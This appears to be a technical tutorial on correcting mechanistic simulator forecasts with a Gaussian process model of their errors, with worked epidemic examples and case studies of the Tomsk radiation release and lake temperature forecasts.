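# Correcting mechanistic forecasts with a Gaussian process model of their errors

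## What the correction does, and how Gaussian process regression works

A mechanistic model, which statisticians call a simulator, forecasts a system by computing the processes that drive it. An epidemic model computes how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, at rates that depend on contact and transmission. A lake model computes how heat moves down through layers of water. A simulator's forecasts are never exactly right, and often the errors follow a pattern. An epidemic simulator with a constant transmission rate forecasts too many cases once people start to stay at home, and one that ignores the day of the week does so every Sunday if clinics report fewer cases on Sundays.

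A Gaussian process is a statistical tool that can learn patterns in a simulator's errors. The forecaster fits it to the differences between past observations and the simulator's output, uses it to predict the next difference, and adds that prediction to the simulator's next forecast. This is post-processing because the simulator's equations don't change.

In an invented example, a simulator forecasts a city's weekly hospital admissions one week ahead. Two weeks ago it forecast 170 admissions and the hospitals counted 150. Last week it forecast 160 and they counted 140. For the coming week it forecasts 150. A residual is the observed value minus the simulator's value, so both residuals are −20. The forecaster could subtract 20 from the new forecast, subtract less, or leave it unchanged. The right choice depends on what caused the errors.

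### Which errors leave a pattern

If the simulator's transmission rate is too high, its forecasts will rise further above the observations the further ahead they go. The natural remedy is to refit the rate, and a good refit should remove most of this pattern.

Or the simulator may lack a mechanism. For example, people may cut their contacts when they hear that hospital wards are filling up, while the simulator holds contact constant. A high transmission rate then fits the epidemic's rise and a low one fits its fall, but no single value fits both. The resulting error remains after refitting and is the main target of the correction. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), whose paper set out the field's standard framework, describe it in their abstract as inadequacy that shows up at "even the best-fitting parameter values".

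Forecast errors may also come from the counts, through a late report, a coding mistake, or chance in who falls ill in which week. If such errors are independent from one week to the next, last week's error doesn't help predict this week's.

Real simulators also have errors from uncertain starting conditions, numerical error in solving the equations, and mismatches of scale between simulator and data, as Wilkinson, Vrettas and colleagues describe in *Quantifying simulator discrepancy in discrete-time dynamical simulators*. But parameters, mechanism and noise matter most for deciding what a correction can do.

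*Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) gives an example of forecast errors that a missing mechanism may explain. Its epidemic simulator held the transmission rate fixed over the forecast period and predicted a turning point in early August poorly. Around the peak, a plain autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own recent values, scored better on every measure. From mid-September the simulator had the lower error in most forecast windows, and its 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the observations. The simulator's errors were therefore worst when transmission was changing fast, as one would expect if the fixed rate caused them.

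In symbols, the observation at time t is

y(t) = f(t, θ) + δ(t) + ε(t).

Here f is the simulator, θ stands for its calibration parameters (the unknown inputs, such as the transmission rate, that a modeller fits to data), δ is the discrepancy (the systematic error that remains at the best parameter values) and ε is observation error. Subtracting the simulator's output from both sides leaves the residual r(t) = δ(t) + ε(t), from which the correction has to recover δ.

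*Bayesian inference* (2024) uses a thought experiment to distinguish δ from ε. If someone could observe the same system repeatedly under the same conditions, ε would differ each time and δ would stay the same, so averaging would reveal δ. Forecasters can't rerun an epidemic, so they usually assume that the discrepancy changes gradually, which lets them treat neighbouring weeks as rough repeats of each other. Everything that follows depends on this assumption or a variant of it, such as the assumption that one Sunday resembles the next.

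Errors can also resemble each other at similar values of variables other than time. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a simulator that models a falling object with the wrong air resistance. It is accurate at low speeds and badly wrong at high speeds. Treating its error as noise of constant size would overstate the error for a slow object and understate it for a fast one. A discrepancy that depends on speed avoids this. The discrepancy can also depend on variables that are not inputs to the simulator, as *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) points out in its own set-up.

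Parameters and discrepancy are harder to separate in practice than in theory. If the modeller fixes θ first and then models the residuals, any error in θ also affects the residuals, and a Gaussian process cannot distinguish that effect from a missing mechanism. This does little harm to next week's forecast, because both kinds of error are worth correcting, but it is a good reason not to interpret the fitted δ as a description of the missing mechanism.

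*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals still show a smooth or correlated pattern after calibration, or when predictions get worse under conditions outside the fitted data. If the residuals look like independent noise, the correction has no pattern to model.

### A probability distribution over error curves

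Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, and assuming a specific form, such as a straight line or a sine wave, would add another error to the simulator's if that form were wrong. A Gaussian process assumes less. It is a probability distribution over functions, and *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook on the subject, defines it by the property that the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. In the admissions example, the discrepancies in any finite set of weeks are jointly normal.

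Two ingredients fix the whole distribution. The mean function gives the expected discrepancy at each time before anyone looks at the residuals, and forecasters usually set it to zero, since a modeller who knew which way the simulator erred would have mended it. The covariance function, or kernel, says how strongly the discrepancies at two times go together. A common example is the squared exponential,

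k(t, t′) = a² exp(−(t − t′)² / 2ℓ²).

The amplitude a is the standard deviation of the discrepancy at any one time, so it measures the typical size of the simulator's systematic errors. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the time over which the discrepancy can change appreciably. If ℓ is a week and a half, the correlation between discrepancies is 0.80 when they are one week apart, 0.41 at two weeks, 0.14 at three and 0.03 at four. Other covariance functions produce rougher curves, or curves that repeat every seven days.

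The model's last parameter is the noise variance σ², the variance of the observation error ε, which comes from the measurements rather than the discrepancy. It adds to the variance of each residual but not to the covariance between residuals from different weeks, because their observation errors are uncorrelated.

These settings trade off against each other. *Regression* demonstrates this on artificial data drawn from a process with length-scale 1, amplitude 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the length-scale fixed at 0.3, the best-fitting noise level fell to 0.00005. The fitted curve bent sharply to pass through neighbouring points that differed only by noise, and its error bars widened rapidly away from the data. With the length-scale fixed at 3, the noise level rose to 0.89 and the model treated most of the real variation as noise. The same residuals can therefore yield a correction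 that changes sharply and fades within days, or one that barely moves. In this demonstration the data clearly supported the true settings over both alternatives, but a dozen weekly residuals would probably give weaker evidence.

### The prediction formulas

Suppose the forecaster has n past residuals and wants the discrepancy at a target time t∗. Under the model, the residuals and the target discrepancy are jointly normal. The standard rule for conditioning one part of a normal distribution on another then gives the answer exactly. The target discrepancy has a normal distribution with

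mean = k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

variance = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗

where

- r is the column of n past residuals;
- K is the n × n table of covariances between the discrepancies at the past times, with k(tᵢ, tⱼ) in row i and column j;
- I is the identity matrix, so that σ²I adds the noise variance down the diagonal of K and nowhere else;
- k∗ is the column of n covariances between the past discrepancies and the target one, and k∗ᵀ is the same column laid on its side;
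- k∗∗ is the variance of the target discrepancy before any data, which is a² for the squared exponential.

Informally, the calculation is like drawing many curves from the Gaussian process, discarding those that run far from the residuals, and looking at where the remaining curves pass at t∗, although the formulas give the result without drawing any curves.

The mean is a weighted sum of the past residuals. The weights depend on the covariance function, the noise and the timing of the residuals, and residuals close in time to the target usually get the largest weights.

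The variance formula does not include r, so once the settings are fixed, the uncertainty depends on when the forecaster observed residuals and not on their values. A run of −60s gives the same interval width as a run of zeros, even if the amplitude is 20 and a −60 should have been nearly impossible. Large residuals widen the interval only if the forecaster re-estimates the amplitude or the noise.

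### One residual by hand

With a single past residual the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers. Take last week's −20 from the admissions example and set the older one aside. Let the discrepancy have a standard deviation of 20, the noise a standard deviation of 10, and let last week's discrepancy have a correlation of 0.8 with the coming week's. Then

K = 20² = 400, σ² = 10² = 100, k∗ = 0.8 × 400 = 320, k∗∗ = 400.

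The mean is 320 / (400 + 100) × (−20) = 0.64 × (−20) = −12.8. The variance is 400 − 320² / 500 = 400 − 204.8 = 195.2, so the standard deviation is about 14. Adding the mean to the simulator's forecast of 150 gives a corrected forecast of 137.2.

The correction subtracts 12.8 rather than the full 20 for two reasons, each of which happens to contribute a factor of 0.8 in this example. First, part of last week's residual was probably noise. The discrepancy accounts for 400 of the 500 units of variance in a residual, so the best estimate of last week's discrepancy is 400/500 of −20, or −16. Second, the discrepancy can change from one week to the next. The correlation between the two weeks is 0.8, so the best estimate for the coming week is 0.8 × −16 = −12.8.

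Without noise, the correction would be −16. If the correlation were zero, there would be no correction and the uncertainty would return to the full 20. Both approach these zero-correlation values as the lead time grows. Under the squared exponential with a length-scale of a week and a half, the same residual shifts a forecast four weeks out by less than half an admission. At long lead times, the corrected forecast is therefore the simulator's forecast with a wider interval around it.

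Under the squared exponential, a second week of the same error makes the correction slightly smaller, about −11.8, because last week's residual has a weight of 0.73 and the older one has a weight of −0.14. This covariance function allows only very smooth curves, and a smooth curve that sat at the same level two weeks running has stopped falling and is probably on its way back to zero. If the older residual had been −10, so that the error was still growing, the correction would have been −13.2. A rougher covariance function, with a correlation of 0.8 at one week and 0.64 at two, gives both residuals positive weight, and two equal residuals then produce a correction of about −14. Whether a repeated error increases the correction therefore depends on the covariance function.

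### The steps in order

1. Run the simulator for the past dates and for the target date. If it is too slow to run as often as the work requires, an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in fitted to a limited number of runs, can replace it.

2. Collect the residuals, observation minus simulator, for the past dates. The parameters may come from an earlier calibration, or there may be none to calibrate: *Synthesizing simulation and field data of solar irradiance* (2018) corrects simulators of sunlight at the ground with no tuning parameter at all.

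3. Fit the Gaussian process to the residuals, which means choosing a covariance function and finding values for the amplitude, length-scale and noise variance.

4. Predict the discrepancy at the target date from the two formulas.

5. Add the predicted discrepancy to the simulator's forecast, and carry its uncertainty along. Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, give the result for known parameters: a normal distribution centred on simulator plus predicted discrepancy, with the variance above. In the example that is 137.2 with a standard deviation of 14. This describes the underlying level of admissions. A forecast of the number that the hospitals will actually count must also include the noise variance, which brings the standard deviation to √(195.2 + 100), about 17, and the 95% interval to roughly 104 to 171.

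Step 5 treats the simulator's parameters as known. When they are uncertain, Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Learning model discrepancy*, sample many values from the parameters' distribution, run the simulator at each value, fit a separate Gaussian process to each run, and take a weighted average of the corrected predictions. The final interval then reflects uncertainty about both the parameters and the discrepancy.

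## The Kennedy–O'Hagan model of simulator error

The correction described so far takes the simulator's parameters as given. Often, though, a forecaster has to learn the parameters and the simulator's errors from the same observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, handle both in one statistical model:

y(t) = ρ f(t, θ) + δ(t) + ε(t).

The simulator f, its calibration parameters θ, the discrepancy δ and the observation error ε are as before, and ρ scales the simulator's output. The method predicts the real process, such as the underlying level of hospital admissions, which is the sum ρ f(t, θ) + δ(t).

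In the paper, t can be any set of known conditions that vary between observations. *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014) gives the example of a drug simulator. The experimenter varies the size and frequency of the tablets, so these make up t. The rates at which the drug moves between compartments of the body are unknown and stay the same throughout, so they belong in θ.

The model assumes that the observation errors ε are independent and normal with a common variance σ², and that the discrepancy is independent of the simulator. Kennedy and O'Hagan note that ε, strictly speaking, also contains the process's own random variation, which in an epidemic would include chance in who falls ill.

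### The scale factor

A simulator can put peaks and troughs in the right places but get their size wrong. *Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use during Accident Response (SECTAR)*, a UK radiation-protection report by Higgins, Burge and colleagues (2005), explains ρ as a correction for this error, with a value below 1 meaning that the simulator's output varies too much and a value above 1 that it varies too little. If the simulator is very poor, ρ can be close to 0, and the Gaussian process then interpolates the observations with little contribution from the simulator.

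Later authors usually set ρ to 1. *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook treatment, and Paulo, in *Calibration and Validation of Computer Models*, both omit it from the equation. One good reason to do so is that many simulators already have a parameter that multiplies their output. If an epidemic simulator multiplies infections by a reporting rate, doubling that rate and halving ρ leaves the predicted observations unchanged.

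The value of ρ also matters at long lead times, when the predicted discrepancy has faded. If the discrepancy averages zero, a simulator forecast of 150 admissions becomes 105 with ρ at 0.7 and stays at 150 with ρ at 1. A forecaster with a dozen weeks of data may not want long-range forecasts to depend on a scale factor estimated from so few observations. This report sets ρ to 1 from here on, which also makes the residual the difference between the observation and the simulator output.

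### What a "true" parameter means in a wrong simulator

If the simulator is wrong, no value of θ makes it match reality everywhere, so it isn't obvious what an estimate of θ represents. Some parameters, such as the acceleration due to gravity, have a physical value, while others, such as the spacing of a computational grid, exist only inside the program. *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice* uses "calibration" for estimating physical parameters and "tuning" for adjusting the others.

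Kennedy and O'Hagan define the true θ in both cases as the best-fitting value, just as a straight line fitted to slightly curved data has a best slope even though no straight line is correct. They accept that it can make sense to treat a parameter as unknown even when its physical value is known, because an inaccurate simulator may predict better with a different value. Higgins and colleagues add that which values count as "correct" depends on the application. The values with the smallest overall squared error may do badly in the areas that matter most, so a modeller might choose others.

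In the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, the likelihood determines what counts as a good fit.

### The likelihood when the simulator is fast

Suppose the simulator runs quickly enough to try any θ. For each candidate value, the forecaster runs it at the n past times and subtracts its output from the observations, which gives a column of residuals r(θ). If the candidate is right, these residuals are discrepancy plus observation error, so they are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance K + σ²I, as before. The log-likelihood is therefore

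log L(θ) = −½ r(θ)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r(θ) − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The formula no longer contains the unknown curve δ, which is a large part of the reason for modelling δ as a Gaussian process. Higgins and colleagues cite simplicity, tractability and flexibility, and almost any other distribution over curves would require computing an integral numerically. The amplitude, length-scale and noise variance all enter through K + σ²I, so the same formula scores them too. The determinant penalizes extreme values. For example, a huge amplitude would make any residuals plausible, but it would also make the determinant large, which worsens the score.

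*Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* credits this residual form to Higdon and colleagues, who extended the framework in *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* (2004). They leave out ρ and separate the simpler case, where the simulator can be run at will, from the case where only a limited number of runs is possible.

Maximising this likelihood can give a different estimate from least squares. In the admissions example, each residual has a variance of 500, and residuals from neighbouring weeks have a covariance of 320. Suppose one transmission rate leaves residuals of −20 and −20 in two neighbouring weeks, and another leaves −15 and +15. Least squares selects the second rate, which has a sum of squares of 450 against 800. The quadratic term in the likelihood, r(θ)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r(θ), is 0.98 for the first rate and 2.5 for the second, so the likelihood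 is about twice as high for the first. This is because a slowly changing discrepancy is more likely to produce a steady error than a swing of 30 admissions in a week.

The best θ therefore depends on the covariance function, so a forecaster who expects a smoother discrepancy is in effect looking for a different value of θ. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) instead defines the best θ as the value that minimizes the squared distance between simulator and reality, summed over all conditions.

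The forecaster multiplies the likelihood by a prior for θ and the settings to get their posterior distribution, up to a constant factor.

### Predicting the real process

For a given θ and given settings, the prediction for the real process at a target time t∗ is the corrected forecast from before, with residuals that now depend on θ:

mean = f(t∗, θ) + k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r(θ).

For a given θ, the predictive distribution is normal, with the corrected forecast as its mean and a variance that does not depend on θ. The full prediction averages these distributions over the posterior of θ. Its mean is the average of the corrected forecasts, and its variance is the shared variance plus the variance of the corrected forecasts over the posterior.

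A change in θ moves the simulator's forecast and the residuals in opposite directions, so the correction cancels part of the change in the forecast. In the one-residual example, the simulator forecasts 150 admissions, last week's residual is −20 and the corrected forecast is 137.2. Suppose another parameter value raises the simulator's output by 10 in both weeks. The simulator's forecast becomes 160, the residual −30 and the correction 0.64 × (−30) = −19.2, so the corrected forecast is 140.8, an increase of only 3.6. If the posterior gave the two parameter values equal weight, uncertainty about θ would raise the variance of the corrected forecast from 195.2 to 198.4.

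This protection disappears as the lead time grows. At four weeks, the correction is close to zero, so almost the whole difference of 10 remains in the forecast.

### Slow simulators and the emulator

Some simulators take hours or days per run, and computing the likelihood may require thousands of runs. For these simulators, Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the output as another unknown function and give it its own Gaussian process, called the emulator. The emulator's covariance function is defined on pairs of inputs (t, θ) and makes outputs at similar times and parameter values highly correlated. The forecaster runs the simulator at a limited number N of chosen inputs, and the emulator predicts its output at all others, with a variance that increases with distance from the chosen inputs.

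The data now consist of N simulator outputs and n observations. Under the model all N + n values are jointly normal, with this covariance for a candidate θ:

| | Simulator runs | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator runs | A | B(θ) |
| Observations | B(θ)ᵀ | C(θ) + K + σ²I |

A holds the emulator covariances among the runs. C(θ) holds those among the uncomputed outputs that the simulator would give at the observation times with parameters θ. B(θ) holds the covariances between the runs and these outputs, so runs made near the candidate θ give the most information about how well it fits. If the modeller keeps the scale factor ρ, B(θ) is multiplied by ρ and C(θ) by ρ².

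With a fast simulator, the observations' covariance was K + σ²I. The emulator adds C(θ) to this and introduces covariances between the observations and the runs. After conditioning on the runs, the emulator's prediction replaces the simulator's output in the residuals, and the emulator's remaining covariance is added to K + σ²I. If the runs are dense enough, that remaining covariance vanishes and the formulas reduce to those for a fast simulator.

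Suppose that in the admissions example the emulator's prediction has a standard deviation of 10, and that last week's residual, now the observation minus the emulator's prediction, is still −20. The variance of the residual rises from 500 to 600. If the emulator's errors in the two weeks are independent, the correction shrinks from −12.8 to −10.7 and the standard deviation of the corrected forecast rises from 14 to 18. If the emulator is wrong by the same amount in both weeks, the correction is −14, because last week's residual then helps predict the emulator's error this week as well as the simulator's.

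The joint model is slow to fit. With 50 observations and 500 runs, the covariance matrix has 550 rows instead of 50, and computation time grows as the cube of its size, so each evaluation takes about 1,300 times as long. Partly for this reason, many later users choose modular fitting and train the emulator on the runs alone. Hankin's *Introducing BACCO, an R Bundle for Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Output* provides software for the 2001 method and applies it to a climate data set.

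### The Tomsk example

On 6 April 1993 an explosion at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia released radioactive material. That September a helicopter survey measured how much ruthenium-106 had settled on the ground. Higgins and colleagues list 812 measurements, of which about 118 were below the detector's limit. Kennedy and O'Hagan used 695, almost exactly the number left without those 118.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's simulator was a Gaussian plume model, which assumes that material drifts downwind and spreads out in a bell-shaped profile around the plume's centre line. Its inputs include the wind, atmospheric stability, and the height and duration of the release. Two inputs, the source term (the amount released) and the deposition velocity (which governs how fast the material settles), were calibration parameters. Vaidyanathan reports that the logarithm of each had a normal prior with a variance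 of 5, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about nine. The discrepancy depended on distance downwind and distance from the centre line. The plume model runs almost instantly, so this example needed no emulator.

Kennedy and O'Hagan worked with the logarithm of deposition, so an additive discrepancy δ multiplies the simulator's output. A δ of −0.2, for example, lowers the predicted deposition by 18%. They compared three methods, giving each one 10, 15, 20 or 25 measurements and scoring its predictions at the 670 sites that none of these subsets included. The first method interpolated the measurements with a Gaussian process and ignored the plume. The second used the plume alone, with the two parameters chosen by least squares. The third was the full model, which combined the plume and the discrepancy.

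With 25 measurements, the root mean squared error in log deposition was 0.36 for the full model, 0.66 for the plume alone and more than 0.7 for interpolation alone. The first two errors correspond to missing the true deposition by factors of about 1.4 and 1.9. With 10 measurements, the factors were about 1.5 for the full model, 2.3 for the plume and 2.1 for interpolation. The full model was more accurate with 10 measurements than either alternative was with 25.

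The full model's uncertainty estimates were less reliable. Kennedy and O'Hagan divided each error by its predicted standard deviation and plotted the results for the fit to 25 measurements. If the 670 scaled errors followed a standard normal distribution, the largest would be expected to be a little over 3. The largest was about 6 for the full model and about 10 for interpolation alone. One likely contributor is that the method estimated the covariance settings from 25 points and then treated them as known.

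The assumption of independent observation errors is also doubtful for the survey data. Higgins and colleagues show that readings at the same spot differed between helicopter passes, mainly because the helicopter flew at different heights. Readings from one pass at a similar height would share an error, and a Gaussian process could fit that error as if it were discrepancy.

Higgins and colleagues tried the method again on the Tomsk data, with random subsets of 20, 40 and 60 measurements, and found a much smaller benefit. The comparison was with a standard plume model whose source term was fitted by least squares. The Bayesian method did slightly better at the edge of the plume, where the readings were below the detection limit, and slightly worse in the interior. Kennedy and O'Hagan ran these Bayesian trials. Higgins had earlier joined Wynn, Brown and colleagues (2001) in *Bayesian Calibration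 of computer models*, the discussion that the journal published with the original paper.

The two results are probably compatible, because they use different scores. The 2005 trial measured error in becquerels per square metre, which gives most weight to the heavily contaminated centre. Higgins and colleagues attribute the method's weaker performance in that trial to its use of logarithms, which gives more weight to the low values at the edge during fitting. They also report that the simulated plume was narrower than the real one even after adjustment. A plume that is too narrow predicts almost nothing near its edges, which is a very large error in logarithms but a small one in becquerels. The discrepancy term therefore had much more to correct on the logarithmic scale used in 2001 than on the scale used in 2005.

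### The full model and pure post-processing

In pure post-processing, the forecaster fixes θ beforehand and learns only δ. This is the full model with a prior that puts all its probability on one value of θ. The forecaster then uses the likelihood to estimate only the covariance settings, and needs to run the simulator just once for each date. A forecaster who receives the output from another team and cannot rerun the simulator has to use this approach.

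The two approaches can give different discrepancies. Least squares finds the θ that brings the simulator closest to the observations, and the correction is then fitted to the remaining residuals. Fitting the full model may instead give a θ that leaves larger but steadier residuals, such as −20, −20 rather than −15, +15, so the discrepancy makes a larger correction. It is hard to tell from the data which split between simulator and discrepancy is nearer the truth, because changes in θ and δ can compensate for each other.

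Post-processing also leaves out the uncertainty about θ, which in the admissions example hardly matters one week ahead but matters more at four.

The 2005 trial included a method close to post-processing, called "kriging with a trend". Kriging is the geostatisticians' term for Gaussian process interpolation. Higgins and colleagues took the shape of the plume from the simulator, fitted it locally to the measurements and interpolated the residuals. In the plume's interior, where most of the contamination lay, the method's errors were broadly similar to those of the full Bayesian method, so estimating θ and δ together brought little improvement there on these data. At the edge, kriging with a trend overestimated the deposition, though by less than kriging without the plume.

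### From filling gaps to forecasting

At Tomsk the task was mostly to estimate values between measured sites on a map. A forecast has observations only from before the target, which makes a large difference even in the admissions example. Suppose the forecaster has two residuals of −20 and uses the squared exponential covariance from before. If the residuals come from the weeks just before and just after the target week, the correction is −19.3 and the corrected value has a standard deviation of 9.6. If they come from the two weeks before the target, the correction is −11.8 and the standard deviation is 13.8.

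More observations improve predictions only at inputs within the observed range. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) demonstrates this with a simple simulator and observations at inputs between 0 and 4. At an input of 1.5, the prediction with a discrepancy term improves as observations accumulate. At 6, extra observations between 0 and 4 don't help. The prediction there is still acceptable, but it gets worse at inputs further from the data.

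The forecast depends increasingly on the simulator and its parameters as it moves beyond the data. According to the same slides, calibration without a discrepancy term gives biased parameter estimates, and therefore biased extrapolation, because different parameter values fit best in different parts of the input range. An epidemic simulator tuned to the rise of a wave has this problem when it forecasts the wave's decline. A discrepancy term can reduce the bias if the forecaster has sound prior knowledge of how the simulator errs. The Tomsk errors don't show how much it would help when extrapolating, because most of the 670 test sites had measurements around them.

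## Training the correction on past forecast errors

A forecaster can train the correction on fitted residuals, which are the differences between the simulator's output and the observations used to calibrate it, or on forecast errors, found by comparing archived forecasts with later observations. A correction trained on fitted residuals can miss the errors that matter most in a forecast.

Fitted residuals are plentiful, because every past observation supplies one. But they tend to be smaller than forecast errors, because the modeller chose the parameters to bring the simulator close to those same observations. This happens even with a perfect simulator. Suppose its output is linear in three parameters, and the modeller fits them by least squares to 12 weekly observations with independent noise of variance σ². The squared residuals then average 0.75σ², whereas squared errors on new observations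 under the same conditions average 1.25σ².

A forecast can also develop errors that barely appear in the residuals from the fitted period. Suppose an epidemic simulator matches today's cases exactly, but its growth rate is 0.02 per day too high because people began to avoid contact this week. The forecast has no error at the forecast origin, the date on which it is made, but it is 15% too high after 7 days (a factor of exp(0.14)) and 32% too high after 14 days (a factor of exp(0.28)). Archived forecasts from earlier slowdowns contain errors of this kind.

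Overlapping forecasts provide fewer independent errors than their number suggests. A team that has issued a 14-day forecast every day for 100 days has 86 complete 14-day errors, but forecasts issued on consecutive days share 13 of their 14 days. If each day adds an independent amount to the error, consecutive errors have a correlation of 13/14, or 0.93. For estimating the average error, the 86 errors provide only as much information as six or seven independent ones.

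Weather forecasters lengthen their record of forecast errors with hindcasts, which are runs of the current simulator from past dates using only the information available then. Because every hindcast uses the current simulator, the record doesn't mix errors from old and new versions. *An ensemble of data-driven weather prediction models for operational sub-seasonal forecasting* (2024) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs hindcasts for the previous 20 years and uses their average error at each lead time to correct the new forecast. An epidemic modeller can do the same, but must refit the parameters at each past origin without later data, or the errors will be smaller than those of real forecasts. A new disease has no 20-year record, so the hindcasts all come from one outbreak.

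### Origin and lead time as inputs

A forecast error has two dates, the origin s and the target s + h, where h is the lead time. Written out, it is

e(s, h) = y(s + h) − f(s + h; s),

where f(s + h; s) is the simulator's forecast from day s for h days later. The simplest approach is to correct each lead time separately. IMPROVER, a weather post-processing system, does this with the previous 30 days of errors at each grid point, according to *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025). Another option is to give recent errors more weight, as *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) does with a decaying average.

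Separate corrections react slowly at long lead times because the newest complete 14-day error comes from a forecast made 14 days ago, or 24 days ago if counts take another ten days to become reliable. A test on past data has to account for this delay. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), for example, trains its corrections only on observations that would have been complete when the forecaster needed them.

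A Gaussian process with both s and h as inputs can use recent short-range errors to help correct a long-range forecast. A simple covariance function for this is

k = a² exp(−(s − s′)² / 2ℓₛ²) exp(−(h − h′)² / 2ℓₕ²),

with one length-scale for origins and another for lead times. Suppose these are 14 days and 7 days. The correlations with the error of today's 14-day forecast are then:

| Past forecast | Difference in origin | Difference in lead time | Correlation |
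|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days ahead, from 14 days ago | 14 days | 0 days | 0.61 |
| 7 days ahead, from 7 days ago | 7 days | 7 days | 0.54 |
| 1 day ahead, from yesterday | 1 day | 13 days | 0.18 |

The 7-day error is almost as informative as the 14-day error because its forecast origin is more recent. Yesterday's one-day error is of little use for predicting an error two weeks ahead.

All three forecasts in the table are for today, so their errors contain the same observation error. The usual noise term σ²I represents the noise in every residual as independent. The forecaster should also add σ² to the covariance between any two errors with the same target date. Otherwise the Gaussian process will treat one unusual count as three separate pieces of evidence.

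This covariance function also assumes that errors are typically as large at a lead time of one day as at 14 days. In temperature forecasts, *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) found that both the average error and its spread grew with lead time. One solution is to divide each error by the typical size at its lead time before fitting, then multiply the predicted correction by that size. Another is to add a covariance term for errors that grow steadily from the forecast origin, as they would if the growth rate were wrong. The same weather study found that modelling errors instead of temperatures gave better predictions from much less training data.

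### Late revisions to the data

Suppose the simulator forecast 150 admissions for last week. Hospitals first report 130 and later raise the figure to 150, so the residual is −20 at first and zero after the revision. With the settings from the one-residual example, using the first residual would lower the coming week's forecast by 12.8, even though the simulator's forecast for last week was correct.

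The latest weeks are often the most informative, so it is usually better to adjust them than to leave them out. The forecaster can scale up a week's first report to account for the share of admissions that tends to arrive late, and give that week a larger noise variance. Raising its noise standard deviation from 10 to 30 reduces the weight on its residual from 0.64 to 0.25. The scaling is needed as well as the larger variance because late reports mostly push counts up, while the noise term has a mean of zero.

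Because counts are revised, each hindcast should start from the counts as they stood on its origin date. If early counts are usually too low, real forecasts will start too low, and the hindcast errors can be used to estimate how much to raise them. Errors from hindcasts that start from the final counts would not include this bias. The residual should be calculated using the version of the observation that the forecast is meant to predict, which is usually the final one.

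### Adding corrections to an ensemble

Many forecasts consist of an ensemble, a set of simulator trajectories with different parameters, starting conditions or weather. To correct the ensemble, the forecaster can draw an error curve from the Gaussian process for each trajectory and add it to that trajectory. Each draw should cover all lead times jointly. Independent daily draws would make the trajectories jagged and would largely cancel over a week, so the interval for the weekly total would be too narrow.

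The forecaster also has to avoid counting the ensemble's spread twice. Suppose the trajectories have a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's discrepancy has an independent standard deviation of 14. Errors measured from the ensemble mean then have a variance of 10² + 14² = 296, because the real weather and the true parameters differ from the ensemble's average. If the forecaster trains the Gaussian process to treat all of this variance as discrepancy, its draws already include the ensemble's spread. At a lead time too long for past residuals to help, adding these draws to the trajectories gives a variance of 396. The standard deviation is then 19.9 instead of 17.2, so the intervals are 16% too wide.

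One remedy is to add the draws to the ensemble mean instead of the individual trajectories. Another is to include the ensemble's own covariance alongside K + σ²I when fitting, so that only the remaining error counts as discrepancy. If the trajectories differ in their parameters, the forecaster can fit a separate correction to each trajectory's residuals, as Gardner and colleagues do. Observation error should also enter only once, so the forecaster should not add it to trajectories that already include reporting noise.

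IMPROVER avoids the problem by calculating the average error of the ensemble mean and applying the same correction to every member, which shifts the ensemble without widening it.

### Lake temperatures in Virginia

Holthuijzen, Gramacy and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing data products, mathematical models, and observations for lake temperature forecasting*, corrected water temperature forecasts for Falling Creek Reservoir, a small reservoir in Virginia. Sensors there record the temperature at ten depths, from the surface to 9 metres. They made the forecasts with the General Lake Model, which gives one answer for each set of inputs, so they ran it with 31 different weather forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to represent uncertainty about the weather. With 900 start dates, 30 lead times and ten depths, this produced 8.37 million simulated temperatures.

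The team first fitted an emulator to the mean and spread of the 31 runs. An ordinary Gaussian process would be far too slow for so much data, so they used the Vecchia approximation, which predicts each value from a small set of others. *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2025) develops this kind of emulator further for the same kind of forecasts, with noise that varies across the inputs.

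They then subtracted the emulator's mean from the sensor readings and fitted a second Gaussian process to the residuals. This bias model had four inputs:

- the day of the year on which the forecast started;
- the depth;
- the lead time, from 1 to 30 days;
- the average temperature at the surface and at 1 metre over the previous five days.

The bias model represents the forecast origin as a day of the year, so it treats an error from the same date last year as close, however much the two years differ. The recent temperature near the surface helps it distinguish a warm spring from a cold one. Each sensor reading appears in up to 30 residuals, one for each lead time, and the model treats the noise in those residuals as independent. This assumption probably matters less for thermometer readings than it would for case counts.

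The residuals measured distance from the emulator's mean, so Holthuijzen and colleagues added only the uncertainty about that mean, not the full spread of the 31 runs, to the bias model's variance. They also ignored a negative covariance between the emulator and the correction. This made the intervals somewhat too wide, which they preferred to making them too narrow.

The training data began in October 2020. From 11 June 2022, the team simulated a year of daily forecasts, adding new data each day. They compared the corrected emulator with the raw simulator ensemble, the emulator without a correction, a corrected emulator without the recent temperature input, and a climatological model. The climatological model is a Gaussian process fitted only to past sensor readings, and it predicts the typical temperature for the date and depth.

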